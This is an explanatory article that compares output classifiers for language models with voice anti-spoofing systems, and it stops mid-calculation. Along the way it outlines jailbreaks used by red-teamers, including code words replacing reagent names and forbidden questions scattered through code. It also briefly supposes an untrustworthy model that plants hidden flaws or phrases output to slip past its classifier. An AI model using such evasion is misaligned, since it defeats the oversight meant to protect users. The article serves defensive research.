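# How reliable are output classifiers at containing generative models? Evidence from speaker verification and language models

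## What is an output classifier, and why compare it with voice security?

An output classifier is a program that inspects what a generative model produces and either blocks whatever it scores as harmful or sends it on for a closer check. A generative model is an AI system that makes new material, such as a large language model that writes text in answer to a prompt or a speech synthesiser that turns written words into a voice. The classifier runs separately from the generative model and only sorts its output.

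A spam filter works the same way. It scores each incoming email, say from 0 to 1, on how closely it resembles junk, and moves any email that scores above a chosen threshold to the junk folder. With a threshold of 0.9, some junk still reaches the inbox. Lowering the threshold to 0.6 lets less junk through but makes a genuine invoice more likely to end up in the junk folder. An output classifier applies the same kind of score and threshold to a chatbot's answers.

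*Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) reports results for a language-model filter with a threshold of this kind. The classifier, Jev, scored each prompt before it reached the model and blocked those that scored above 0.50. It blocked 517 of the 520 requests in AdvBench, a collection of harmful instructions, and 181 of the 200 unsafe prompts in XSTest, a test set that mixes unsafe prompts with harmless ones that resemble them. It also blocked 24 of the harmless prompts in XSTest.

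Those figures include both kinds of error a check can make. A false accept is harmful material, or fake speech, that the check lets through. A false reject is harmless material, or genuine speech, that it blocks. Jev made 22 false accepts on the two sets of harmful prompts, and 24 false rejects.

### Where a check can sit

In another arrangement, prompts with middling scores go through to the language model, and Jev also scores the answer before the user gets it. According to *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026), most production systems filter the prompt and the response separately, and each filter requires its own run of a guard model.

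Scoring the prompt and the response separately can miss a harmful response whose meaning depends on the prompt. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, describes attackers who told a model to replace the names of chemical reagents with innocent words such as "food flavorings". The resulting recipe looks harmless unless it is read with the prompt that set up the code. The paper's remedy is an exchange classifier, which scores the prompt first, then scores the response in small batches as the model generates it, each time with the whole conversation so far as context.

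A check can also run inside the model. A language model computes a large set of intermediate numbers, called activations, on the way to each word, and a probe is a small classifier that takes those numbers as input instead of the text. Probes need little extra computation because the model has already done most of it. They require access to the model's internals, so a company that rents a model from someone else and receives only text has to use filters outside the model.

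All of these serve containment, which means keeping harmful material from reaching people who could act on it, whatever goes on inside the model. The familiar threat is misuse, where the model is an ordinary product and a user wants something from it that its developer has forbidden. Cunningham and colleagues test their classifiers against this threat. They asked red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its faults, to look for a universal jailbreak, meaning a single strategy that gets the guarded model to answer most of a set of forbidden questions, in this case eight related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

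An output classifier may also have to contain a model that is itself untrustworthy. Such a model could produce harmful output that nobody requested, such as a hidden flaw in a customer's program, or phrase its output so that the classifier scores it as harmless. Here the user may be the victim. The classifier still compares a score with a threshold, but a good result against misuse does not show that it would contain such a model, because in a misuse test the model is not working against the classifier.

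### Speaker verification and its three kinds of trial

Speaker verification is the task of deciding from a recording whether a speaker is who they claim to be. A telephone bank might use it in place of a password. The customer first records a sample, called the enrolment recording. When someone later calls and claims to be that customer, the system compares the new recording with the stored one, computes a score, and accepts the caller if the score is above a threshold. Researchers call each comparison a trial.

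*t-DCF* (2018), a paper on how to measure the errors of such systems, distinguishes three kinds of trial. In a target trial the true customer is speaking, and these are the only trials the bank wants to accept. In a nontarget trial another person is speaking in their own voice. In a spoof trial an attacker imitates the customer's voice by replaying a recording of it, synthesising it from text, or using voice conversion, which makes one person's speech sound like another's.

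Designers build speaker verifiers to tell a customer's voice from other people's, which leaves them exposed to spoofs made to sound like the customer. *t-DCF* describes the worst case, in which the spoof's scores follow the same distribution as the customer's. A verifier that wrongly rejects the customer 1% of the time will then also reject the spoof 1% of the time and accept it the other 99%. Making the verifier better at recognising the customer therefore makes it accept more of these spoofs.

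Voice systems add a countermeasure, a detector that separates bona fide (genuine human) speech from spoofed speech. It does not check who is speaking. An impostor's own voice is bona fide speech, so the countermeasure should accept it and the verifier should reject it. A caller gets in only if both checks accept. Some of the countermeasure's false accepts therefore do no damage, since a spoof that sounds human but nothing like the customer still fails at the verifier. King (2026), in *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection*, notes that "countermeasure" implies that the target of the attack is an automated system, while "deepfake detector" implies a human listener. The two tasks are closely related, and current countermeasures are essentially deepfake detectors.

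The countermeasure corresponds to an output classifier. It scores something that a generative model may have made, and it has no control over the model.

### From the first NIST evaluation to ASVspoof 5

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held its first public evaluation of speaker verification errors in 1996 (*Speaker Recognition Evaluation 1996*, 2015). Every team receives the same recordings and returns its scores without knowing the speakers' true identities. Gonzalez-Rodriguez explains in *Evaluating Automatic Speaker Recognition systems* (2014) that for most of the evaluations' history, teams also had to fix their threshold in advance, so a system that separated speakers very well could still do badly if its builders chose the threshold poorly.

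From the start, NIST has ranked systems by a detection cost function, a weighted sum of the two error rates. According to *NIST Speaker Recognition Evaluation Chronicles* (Przybocki, Martin and Le, 2006), the function at that time treated failing to recognise the target speaker as ten times as serious as accepting someone else, and assumed that the target was speaking in one trial out of a hundred. NIST chose these values to suit possible applications, regardless of the actual mix of trials in the test. A target that rare fits surveillance, where an analyst searches many calls for one voice. At a bank, nearly every caller is genuine, and the relative seriousness of the two errors is also different. *Analysis of the NIST 2024 Speaker Recognition Evaluation* (Singer, Greenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2024 round as the latest in the series. In that round, NIST still used a detection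 cost as the main measure, but treated the two errors as equally serious and assumed a target in one trial out of a hundred or two hundred (NIST evaluation plan, 2024).

In the classic NIST set-up, the impostors are other people talking normally. Work on deliberate fakes was scattered until 2013, when the Interspeech conference in Lyon held the first special session on spoofing. *Spoofing and countermeasures for automatic speaker verification*, by the session's organisers Evans, Kinnunen and Yamagishi, collects the attack results up to then. In one early experiment, synthetic speech raised a verifier's false accept rate from 0% to over 70%, though with only 20 speakers. A larger experiment, with about 300 speakers, reached 91%. Researchers had mostly built each detector with knowledge of the attack it would face, which a bank will not have, and Evans and colleagues considered the resulting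 performance estimates "at best optimistic". Yamagishi, Kinnunen and colleagues (2017), in *Introduction to the Issue on Spoofing and Countermeasures for Automatic Speaker Verification*, recall a debate in Lyon on whether such research was relevant.

The ASVspoof challenges grew out of that session and gave the field common data. Sixteen teams entered in 2015. According to King, their detectors were nearly perfect on the spoofing methods used in training but very poor on one speech synthesiser that was not. The 2017 edition turned to replayed recordings, which a layperson can produce with ordinary consumer devices. Researchers later found digital silence and traces of telephone processing in some of the files, which made the task trivial in some cases. The 2019 edition had 63 teams and added speech generated by deep neural networks. The 2021 edition added the effects of transmission and compression,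 and *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) puts its size at over a million utterances.

*ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2026) reports on the most recent edition, which 53 teams entered. Its database has almost 2,000 speakers, each recorded on their own equipment, whereas earlier databases had about 100, recorded in studio conditions. It is also the first to include adversarial attacks, which are fakes that the attacker has processed specifically to fool the countermeasure or the verifier. To rank stand-alone countermeasures, the organisers replaced the equal error rate with a detection cost function. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where false accepts and false rejects are equally frequent, but a real user has to set the threshold beforehand and seldom cares equally about the two errors.

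### What carries over, and what does not

Voice security is a useful comparison because it has a much longer record of testing. Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers, the predecessors of the system that Cunningham and colleagues describe, date from 2025. Voice researchers have run blind tests of the same basic device for some thirty years, and for more than ten they have tested whether it can catch the output of generative models.

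| | Voice security | Guarded language model |
|---|---|---|
| Who attacks | Someone posing as an enrolled customer | A user who wants forbidden help, or the model itself |
| What the check scores | The recording that the caller submits | The model's text, sometimes with the prompt or the model's activations |
| False accept | A spoof passes as genuine speech | Harmful text gets through |
| False reject | Genuine speech fails the check | A harmless answer fails the check |
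| Cost of a false accept | Typically fraud against one account | Anything from a rude reply to real help with a weapon |
| Cost of a false reject | A customer cannot get into their account | A user loses a legitimate answer |

The word "miss" has opposite meanings in the two literatures. In *ASVspoof 5*, a miss is genuine speech that the countermeasure rejects, and a false alarm is a spoof that it accepts. In content moderation, a miss is harmful material that gets through, and a false alarm is harmless material that the filter blocks. The meanings are reversed because each field names its errors after what the detector is meant to find. Speech researchers treat the genuine voice as the target, so a high score means "genuine", while moderators look for harm, so a high score means "harmful". Usage also varies within the speech papers. Evans and colleagues describe a European project that used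 "false acceptance rate" for the rate at which the system labelled genuine callers as attackers, and *t-DCF* defines a miss as the rejection of a genuine speaker but elsewhere describes a countermeasure as "missing" an attack. The terms "false accept" and "false reject", as defined above, avoid this ambiguity.

The comparison is weakest on what makes a label correct. Whether a recording is synthetic is a fact about its origin, and the ASVspoof organisers know which files are spoofed because they and their partners generated the spoofs. There is no such record to show whether a text is harmful. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives two easy cases: a model should help with college chemistry homework but not with the synthesis of Schedule 1 chemicals. Many chemistry requests fall between the two. To decide whether an attack had succeeded, Sharma and colleagues (2025),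 in *Constitutional Classifiers*, had a language model grade each response against a rubric, which listed the topics a full answer would cover. The model checked how many of those topics the response addressed, how technically deep it was, and whether it offered concrete steps. Cunningham and colleagues count a response as harmful if its rubric score is at least half that of a model without safeguards. A threshold of a third or two thirds could have changed the number of false accepts without any change to the classifier or the texts.

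Much simpler judgements go wrong too. The Jev experiments used a keyword detector to count the language model's refusals, and the detector recorded a refusal when the model had given a harmless reply to a question about pineapples joining political parties.

Labelling speech is a little less straightforward than this contrast suggests. Wang and colleagues report that some participants questioned the definition of a spoof because neural codecs, compression programs built on neural networks, can leave the same kind of traces in genuine speech that synthesis leaves in fake speech. For the challenge, a spoof is any speech produced by text-to-speech or voice conversion, a convention that settles the labels. The use of synthetic speech also doesn't reliably indicate an intent to deceive. King mentions synthetic voices for people with motor neurone disease, and a countermeasure would presumably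 reject a genuine bank customer who used one, even though it had classified the audio correctly.

A voice attacker also has more direct control over what the classifier scores than a chatbot's user does. Voice attackers make the recording themselves, so they can prepare a hundred versions, process each one, and send the most promising. A chatbot's user writes only the prompt, and the model writes the text that the output classifier scores. The user has to steer the model towards wording that passes the check and is still useful afterwards. Codes like the food flavourings can do this, but Cunningham and colleagues found that such tricks tend to make the model's answers worse, by amounts that vary widely between tricks. Voice attackers also have to meet two demands, since their recording must pass as human and sound like the customer, but they control every sample of the audio. Success rates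 for spoofs are therefore a doubtful guide to what a chatbot's user can achieve, but a better guide to the danger from an untrustworthy model, which, like the voice attacker, produces what the classifier scores.

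## How do these classifiers reach a decision?

Engineers now build speech countermeasures and language-model classifiers in much the same way. They take a large neural network that already models speech or text well, add a small component that turns its features into a score, and train the result on examples that should and should not pass.

### From a recording to a score

A four-second recording in ASVspoof 5 is a list of 64,000 numbers, each giving the height of the sound wave at one instant. *USTC-KXDIGIT System Description for ASVspoof5 Challenge* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a countermeasure that starts from this list. Its first part, the front end, is a pretrained speech model called wav2vec 2.0, which computes a vector of 1,024 numbers for every 20 milliseconds of audio, or about 200 vectors for four seconds. Another 24 layers then adjust each vector using the others,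 so that it also reflects the surrounding sounds.

The second part, the back end, turns these vectors into a single number, the countermeasure's score. One of the back ends Chen and colleagues used is AASIST, a network that relates features at different times and frequencies to one another and keeps the strongest signs of manipulation.

The back end can be tiny. In *Exploring WavLM Back-ends for Speech Spoofing and Deepfake Detection*, Stourbe, Miara and colleagues (2024) used WavLM, a pretrained model with about 94 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Their simplest back end has 1,551, of which 13 are weights for averaging the outputs of WavLM's layers and the rest belong to one final layer that computes the score. They average all the layers because the top ones mostly carry information about the words, while the lower and middle ones carry more about the sound itself.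 A back end with about a million parameters had a slightly lower equal error rate than the simplest one on the team's own development data (1.82% against 1.89%), but a higher one on the organisers' progress set (1.13% against 1.01%).

Most of the processing therefore happens in the pretrained model, which learned about speech from unlabeled recordings. WavLM's developers trained it on 960 hours of recordings, often with noise or a second voice mixed in, by having it predict what belonged in masked stretches of speech. This training involved no fakes. In *Automatic speaker verification spoofing and deepfake detection using wav2vec 2.0*, Tak, Todisco and colleagues (2022) started with a model trained only on genuine speech and continued its training on the detection task (fine-tuning). They obtained the lowest equal error rates reported at the time on two ASVspoof 2021 databases.

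Wang and colleagues report that the top five entries in ASVspoof 5's open condition, which allowed pretrained models, all used wav2vec 2.0 or WavLM. Chen and colleagues entered both the open condition and the closed condition, which did not allow pretrained models. Their equal error rate was 2.59% in the open condition and 14.33% in the closed condition. The gap is not due only to the pretrained model, because their open entry was also trained on more labelled speech, including the company's own.

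### The cues, and why builders distort their training data

A countermeasure learns which cues to use from recordings labelled bona fide or spoofed. Training adjusts its parameters until its scores separate the two groups. The useful cues are mostly artefacts, small traces that a synthesiser leaves in the sound. Chen and colleagues note that some artefacts are local, others extend over the whole recording, and both kinds vary between synthesisers.

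Rohdin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *BUT Systems and Analyses for the ASVspoof 5 Challenge*, examined which traces carry over to unfamiliar fakes. They plotted the features that their detector computed for speech from synthesisers absent from its training data. Three of these synthesisers stood out from the rest, probably because they share components with synthesisers in the training data. YourTTS, for example, builds on VITS, which was in the training set. Fakes made by unit selection were hard to tell from genuine speech. Unit selection is an older method that joins fragments of real recordings, so most of the resulting audio is a human voice. These results suggest that the detector had learned the traces of particular components rather than a general mark of artificial speech.

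Rohdin and colleagues also tried training labels that named the speaker of every recording, fake or genuine. The equal error rate on development data rose from 12.2% to 13.6%. Voices probably differ from each other more than genuine speech differs from fake speech, and a detector that has to track both differences is worse at detecting fakes.

A detector with millions of parameters can also learn accidental features of its training data, like the digital silences that made part of the 2017 challenge trivial. The usual remedy is data augmentation, in which builders randomly distort copies of the training recordings with background noise, room echo or compression, and keep the labels unchanged. Because the distortions affect both genuine and fake speech, they don't help tell the two apart, and the detector has to learn traces that survive them. Teams in ASVspoof 5 had a particular reason to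 do this, because the organisers had compressed some of the evaluation recordings but none of the training ones.

Stourbe and colleagues measured the effect on one detector, using the larger back end throughout. "Frozen" means they left WavLM's parameters unchanged and trained only the back end.

| WavLM | Augmentation | Equal error rate on development data |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | None | 6.78% |
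| Frozen | Noise and echo | 8.78% |
| Fine-tuned | None | 6.41% |
| Fine-tuned | Noise and echo | 3.37% |
| Fine-tuned | Noise, echo and compression | 2.18% |
| Fine-tuned | RawBoost | 28.91% |

Fine-tuning and augmentation each did little or nothing alone, but together they cut the error rate by two thirds. Not all other teams found that fine-tuning helped. In *Towards Scalable AASIST* (2025), which also used ASVspoof 5 data, wav2vec 2.0 had an equal error rate of 8.76% when frozen and 21.67% when fine-tuned. Overfitting may explain why the studies differ. Wav2vec 2.0 had some 300 million parameters to adjust, about three times as many as WavLM, and Stourbe and colleagues had added a penalty that kept WavLM's parameters close to their pretrained values.

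The last row of the table is also hard to reconcile with other results. RawBoost imitates the distortions of telephone equipment. Tak, Kamble and colleagues (2021), who developed it, reported in *RawBoost* that it improved a detector by 27% on telephone-style data. *Generalizable Detection of Audio Deepfakes* (2025) found it the most effective of several augmentations, though even plain white noise helped. But it made Stourbe and colleagues' detector much worse. Builders evidently have to test each augmentation on the system they mean to use.

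Chen and colleagues also augmented the spoofed speech by running genuine training recordings through additional synthesis programs, which widened the range of artefacts in the training set.

### Averaging several systems

Strong entries usually combine several detectors. Stourbe and colleagues combined three, using logistic regression to weight their scores. The combination had an equal error rate of 1.10% on their development data, compared with 1.82% for the best single detector. Chen and colleagues combined twelve, made from three architectures and four selections of training data, and set the weights by hand.

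Averaging helps when the detectors make different mistakes. All twelve of Chen and colleagues' detectors use wav2vec 2.0, and only four also use hand-designed measurements of the sound's frequencies. A fake that leaves no trace in the wav2vec features would probably get past most of the twelve, so they don't amount to twelve independent detectors.

### From written rules to a trained classifier

A Constitutional Classifier begins with a constitution, a document that lists in ordinary language what the classifier should block and what it should allow. Sharma and colleagues' constitution for chemical weapons forbids help with acquiring, producing, formulating or weaponising the most tightly controlled chemicals. The list of permitted topics is much longer and includes the chemistry of cooking, batteries and fireworks.

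The permitted list also includes harmful activities unrelated to chemical weapons, such as counterfeiting money or running a phishing scam. A classifier that follows this constitution should let them pass and leave them to other safeguards. It detects only one kind of harm, which helps keep it from blocking ordinary conversations.

Several steps lead from the constitution to a classifier:

1. A language model without safety training writes prompts that cover every category on both lists, then writes harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removes any refusals that slipped in.
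2. Software varies these examples by translating them, paraphrasing them, and wrapping them in known jailbreak techniques. A language model also invents new attacks from descriptions of old ones.
3. The developers add a pool of harmless prompts and answers collected from contractors, to limit false rejects.
4. They fine-tune a language model on the whole collection, so that it produces a score instead of a reply.

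The second step is like adding noise to speech. A forbidden recipe is still forbidden when translated into French, and training on the translation discourages the classifier from relying on particular English words. Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers generally caught more attacks at the same rate of false rejects when they used more training data, more kinds of variation or a larger model.

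Because the examples come from rules, the developers can respond to a new threat by rewriting the constitution and generating new data. But the labels can only be as good as the models that wrote the examples. Sharma and colleagues warn that low-quality synthetic attacks can make a classifier worse, and they recommend checking that each attack gets a harmful answer from an unprotected model.

### Scoring an answer while the model writes it

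A countermeasure can wait for the end of a recording before deciding. Chatbots normally show each piece of an answer as soon as the model generates it, so a check that waited for the last word would come too late. Sharma and colleagues' output classifier therefore computes a new score after every token, the word or part of a word that a language model produces at each step.

Suppose a user has tricked a model into explaining how to purify a restricted chemical. The answer opens with general remarks about purification, and the scores stay low. As the answer turns to specific steps, the scores rise. When a score crosses the threshold, the system stops the answer and the user receives nothing more.

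The score after each token estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, given the part written so far. In training, every opening portion of an answer has the same label as the complete answer. A later low score cannot restart a halted answer, so whether an answer is halted depends on its highest score so far. Training on the highest score alone proved unstable because each example then adjusts the classifier at only one token. To account for this, Sharma and colleagues began by training on the score at every token and gradually shifted to the highest score so far.

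An output classifier can stop an answer partway through, but it cannot take back text the user has already received. To measure how much harmful information gets out, Sharma and colleagues took about 10,000 answers that attacks had drawn from a model. Where the classifier had stopped an answer, they kept only the text before that point. They then used a language model to check what was left and found harmful information in 117 cases, a little over 1% of the attacks. That share is small, but it depends on what the language model classified as harmful.

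The software around the classifier also has to work. In one round of testing, a programming error let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. One tester seemed to have found a universal jailbreak, but the classifier had scored the answers correctly and the jailbreak depended on this error.

### What the prompt adds

The sentence "Add the second flavouring slowly and keep the mixture cool" is harmless in answer to a question about ice cream, but it is part of a weapons recipe if the user has set up the "food flavorings" code. An output-only classifier receives the same text in both cases, so it has to give both the same score. Any threshold that blocks the recipe therefore also blocks the ice cream answer. More training data would not help, because the information that separates the two cases is not in the classifier's input.

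The first Constitutional Classifiers had a separate classifier for the prompt, trained in part on attempts to set up a secret code, but Cunningham and colleagues found ways around it. In one attack, the user scatters a forbidden question across a long piece of computer code, a word or two in each function, and asks the model to put the pieces together and answer. The prompt looks like programming, and the user can also ask for the answer in a disguised form, which hides it from the output classifier because that classifier doesn't receive the prompt.

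An exchange classifier receives both the prompt and the reply, so it can connect a code word with its definition. The scattered question also becomes easier to detect once the model starts to reassemble it. Cunningham and colleagues needed no new training method and simply ran their existing prompt classifier on the growing conversation as the model replied. In tests with human attackers, serious breaches per attempt fell by about half.

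The earlier output classifier was a fairly small model, and using a larger one to process every answer increased the safeguards' computation by about 50%. An exchange classifier is also limited because it receives only one conversation. Some of Sharma and colleagues' testers split a harmful task into innocent-looking questions, and if a user spreads such questions over several conversations, no single exchange contains the whole task.

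The current design keeps the exchange classifier but runs it on only a small share of traffic. A probe first checks all traffic and sends whatever looks suspicious to the classifier.

### The probe

The activations that a probe takes as input reflect the whole conversation up to the current token. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results, and converts the sum into a probability:

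$$z_t = w_1a_1 + w_2a_2 + \dots + w_na_n + b, \qquad p_t = \sigma(z_t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z_t}}$$

Here $a_1$ to $a_n$ are the activations at token $t$, and training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. The sigmoid function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A sum of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a sum of 3 gives 0.95, and a sum of −3 gives 0.05.

Cunningham and colleagues calculate how much computation the probe needs for a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations in each. The probe performs one multiplication and one addition for each activation, which comes to about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters, which is small for a language model, needs about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

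Because its formula is so simple, the probe needs careful training. The labels describe whole exchanges, but the probe has to classify token by token. Cunningham and colleagues made two changes to deal with this mismatch.

**Averaging over 16 tokens.** A single word can produce a freakishly high sum in a harmless answer, and one high score is enough to stop the answer for good. In training, the probe therefore uses the average of the last 16 sums:

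$$\bar z_t = \frac{z_t + z_{t-1} + \dots + z_{t-15}}{16}$$

Suppose one token has a sum of 8 and the 15 before it have sums of −2. That token alone would give a probability above 0.999, but the average over all 16 is −1.375, which gives about 0.2, so the answer continues. A passage that is harmful throughout keeps the average high. In Cunningham and colleagues' tests, windows much shorter or longer than 16 tokens let more attacks through. When the probe is in use, the system replaces the window with a running average that gives older tokens less and less weight, because this requires storing only one number.

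**Weighting the loss.** The loss measures how far the predictions are from the labels, and training reduces it. Suppose two exchanges have the same harmless opening, but one goes on to give weapons instructions and is labelled "harmful", while the other stays innocent and is labelled "harmless". At each token of the opening, an ordinary loss pulls the predicted probability of harm, $p$, towards 1 for the first exchange and towards 0 for the second. The combined loss, $-\log p - \log(1-p)$, is smallest at $p = 0.5$, so the probe would learn to give an innocent opening an even chance of being harmful. This is a poor basis for deciding whether to stop the answer now, although it is a reasonable forecast of how the exchange will end.

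The remedy is to give each token's loss a weight that depends on the probe's own score there:

$$L = \sum_t g_t\,\ell_t, \qquad g_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_s e^{\bar z_s/\tau}}$$

In this formula, $\ell_t$ is the ordinary loss at token $t$. A function called a softmax turns the scores into the weights $g_t$, which add up to 1. The constant $\tau$ controls how strongly the highest scores dominate, and Cunningham and colleagues set it to 1.

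For example, if an exchange has three scored tokens with averaged sums of −3, −3 and 3, the first two get weights of about 0.0025 each and the third gets 0.995. If the exchange is harmful, the two low scores disagree with the label but add almost nothing to the loss, and the third score agrees with it, so the total loss is small. If the exchange is harmless, the third score is wrong and carries nearly all the weight, so the loss is large. This matches how the system is used, since a harmful answer must trigger the probe at least once and a harmless one must never trigger it.

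Cunningham and colleagues tested both changes by removing them. On a fixed collection of about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks, the probe did worst with neither change, better with either one, and best with both. It also did better than versions trained on the highest score so far, the method that Sharma and colleagues had used. When the probe used activations from every layer, about 1.4% of the attacks got through. That was better than the smaller of two separate classifiers and nearly as good as the larger, a fine-tuned version of Claude Haiku 4.5, with all three set to refuse the same share of ordinary conversations. The comparison overstates the probe's performance in one respect, because the probe flagged more harmless scientific questions than the other two did. The attackers behind the collection had also not been working against this probe, so the 1.4% figure is weak evidence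 of how well it would stop people trying to get past it.

### Guard models that anyone can download

Anthropic does not publish its classifiers, but other developers publish theirs. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a family of open-weight classifiers, which anyone can download and run, with between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters. They cover a broad range of harms, from violence to copyright violation, and have a third label, "controversial", for material on which reasonable policies differ. To find such material, the developers trained a strict and a lenient version of the classifier and applied the label wherever the two disagreed. Whoever runs the classifier can decide whether to block controversial text. One version scores complete texts and another scores each token as the chatbot generates it, but both are separate from the chatbot and have to process everything it writes.

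*PGuard* (2026), a more recent paper from Alibaba, describes a guard that takes the chatbot's own activations as input, as Anthropic's probe does. To address the labelling problem, its developers marked harmful and harmless segments within each training example, so the guard doesn't have to infer where the harm occurs from a single label for the whole example. This takes more labelling work than Anthropic's method. Some versions also carry forward a summary of earlier tokens, which helps when the harm builds up over a passage.

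Alibaba measured the added running time at 0.82% to 2.26% on a model with 122 billion parameters. On a smaller model, *PGuard* had an F1 score of 0.836 for recognising harmful prompts, and the token-by-token Qwen3Guard had 0.834. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls both when a guard misses harmful text and when it flags harmless text. Of the harmful answers that *PGuard* detected, it flagged 86% within the first tenth of the text. It gives a separate probability for each category of harm, and the operator can set a different threshold for each.

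## How are false accepts traded against false rejects?

Every classifier described so far produces a score, and its operator has to choose the threshold. As with the spam filter, lowering the threshold reduces false accepts but increases false rejects. If the scores of harmful and harmless text overlap, no threshold eliminates both kinds of error.

### One threshold, two errors

How much of one error it costs to reduce the other depends on how far the scores overlap. Take an imaginary filter whose scores follow a bell curve (a normal distribution) for harmless answers and another bell curve of the same width for harmful ones, with the two centres 3.68 standard deviations apart. These assumptions are enough to calculate both error rates at any threshold:

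| Harmless answers blocked (false rejects) | Harmful answers let through (false accepts) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8% |
| 3.3% | 3.3% |
| 1% | 9% |
| 0.1% | 28% |
| 0.05% | 35% |
| 0.01% | 52% |

Every row describes the same filter at a different threshold. Cutting false rejects from 3.3% to 0.05% makes false accepts about ten times as common.

Real filters behave similarly. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) compares several monitors for language models, each with its threshold set to flag 1% of 10,000 harmless opening messages from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. At that setting, the guard models gpt-oss-safeguard and WildGuard let through 162 and 177 of 344 harmful requests, respectively. When the thresholds were changed to flag only 0.2% to 0.5% of the WildChat messages, they let through 270 and 258.

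Speech researchers usually plot the false accept rate against the false reject rate on a detection error trade-off (DET) curve, which Martin, Doddington and colleagues introduced in *The DET Curve in Assessment of Detection Task Performance* (1997). Each point on the curve stands for one threshold, and a better system has a curve closer to the bottom left corner. Changing the threshold only moves a system along its curve, so bringing the curve closer to that corner requires a better classifier.

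The axes of a DET curve are stretched so that distances correspond to standard deviations of a bell curve. The step from 0.1% to 1% takes up about as much room as the step from 10% to 30%, though on an ordinary axis the second step would be over twenty times longer. This keeps small error rates readable and spreads out systems that would crowd into one corner of an ordinary plot. If the scores follow bell curves, the DET curve is a straight line. Martin and colleagues also marked on each curve the threshold with the lowest weighted cost and the threshold that the system's builders had chosen, and a wide gap between the two marks means that the builders chose badly.

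### The equal error rate

In the table above, both error rates are 3.3% at the same threshold, so the imaginary filter's equal error rate (EER) is 3.3%. On a DET curve, the EER is the point where the curve crosses the diagonal along which the two rates are equal. A finite set of test scores may have no threshold at which the rates match exactly, in which case researchers interpolate between the nearest thresholds.

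The EER is popular because it reduces a whole curve to one number without requiring a decision about how much each kind of error matters. It also gives a fair first indication of how well a system separates two kinds of material. Wang and colleagues retested four of the five best open-condition countermeasures from ASVspoof 5 on a sample of the challenge data and found EERs from 3.30% to 4.33%.

They nevertheless dropped the EER as the challenge's main measure, partly because a user has to set the threshold in advance. An evaluator finds the EER threshold afterwards, by checking which recordings were fake and adjusting the threshold until the two error rates are equal. A bank can't do this for future calls because it doesn't know which ones will be fake. A threshold chosen on old data may also behave differently on new data. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*,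 the thresholds that flagged 1% of the WildChat messages flagged 2.0% to 3.6% of harmless messages from a second collection.

A user who cares much more about false accepts than false rejects, or the reverse, will choose a threshold far from the equal error rate (EER) point, and a system's performance there can be surprising. In *Beyond ROC-AUC*, Ahmed and Imtiaz (2026) tested two speaker verifiers on the same recordings. The older one, x-vector, had an EER of 8.4%, and the newer one, ECAPA-TDNN, had an EER of 0.9%. They then set each system's threshold so that it accepted only one impostor in a thousand. ECAPA-TDNN still accepted 94.9% of genuine speakers, but x-vector accepted only 45.3%, compared with 91.6% at its EER threshold.

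A system with a lower EER can perform worse at a stricter threshold. In the same study, the face recogniser FaceNet had a lower EER than ArcFace (3.9% against 4.4%), but at one false match in a thousand, ArcFace recognised more genuine pairs (92.2% against 91.4%). A buyer who needed that level of security and chose by EER would have picked the less accurate system at that setting. The difference is small, and Ahmed and Imtiaz concede that their method may understate the uncertainty because the same faces appear in many pairs.

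### Putting a price on each error

The detection cost function (DCF) weights the two errors explicitly, whereas the EER does so only implicitly. Let $p$ be the base rate, the share of all items that are harmful or spoofed. Let $C_{fa}$ and $C_{fr}$ be the costs of one false accept and one false reject. At a threshold $\tau$, the check lets through a share $P_{fa}(\tau)$ of the harmful items and blocks a share $P_{fr}(\tau)$ of the harmless ones.

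An item picked at random is harmful with probability $p$, and the check then lets it through with probability $P_{fa}(\tau)$. It is harmless with probability $1-p$, and the check then blocks it with probability $P_{fr}(\tau)$. The average cost per item is therefore

$$\text{cost}(\tau) = C_{fr}\,(1-p)\,P_{fr}(\tau) + C_{fa}\,p\,P_{fa}(\tau).$$

Dividing by $C_{fa}\,p$ changes the units but not which threshold is cheapest. It leaves a formula with a single weight, $\beta$:

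$$\text{DCF}(\tau) = \beta\,P_{fr}(\tau) + P_{fa}(\tau), \qquad \beta = \frac{C_{fr}\,(1-p)}{C_{fa}\,p}.$$

For ASVspoof 5, Wang and colleagues assumed that one recording in twenty is a spoof and that a false accept costs ten times as much as a false reject. That gives

$$\beta = \frac{1 \times 0.95}{10 \times 0.05} = 1.90.$$

The formula gives nearly twice as much weight to the rate of false rejects as to the rate of false accepts, even though each false accept carries ten times the penalty of a false reject. This is because genuine recordings outnumber spoofs by 19 to 1, so each percentage point of false rejects affects 19 times as many recordings as a percentage point of false accepts.

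A check that accepts everything has $P_{fa} = 1$ and $P_{fr} = 0$, so its DCF is exactly 1. Any check with a DCF above 1 does more damage than having no check at all. With the challenge's weight, a countermeasure running at an EER of 3.3% has a DCF of $1.90 \times 0.033 + 0.033$, or about 0.1, so it removes nine tenths of the cost of leaving the door open. (Where a countermeasure works together with a speaker verifier, the formula needs further terms for the verifier's errors.)

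The weight $\beta$ also determines when to block. Suppose a certain score is $k$ times as likely to come from a harmful item as from a harmless one. The expected cost of letting items with that score through is proportional to $k\,p\,C_{fa}$, and the expected cost of blocking them to $(1-p)\,C_{fr}$. Blocking has the lower expected cost when $k$ is greater than $\beta$. In ASVspoof 5, a system should therefore reject a recording if its score is more than 1.9 times as likely to come from a spoof as from genuine speech. An operator can apply this rule directly only if the scores are calibrated, so that each one corresponds to a known value of $k$.

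Weapons-related answers from a chatbot call for quite different numbers. Suppose that one exchange in 100,000 is harmful and that a false accept costs 100 times as much as a false reject. Then

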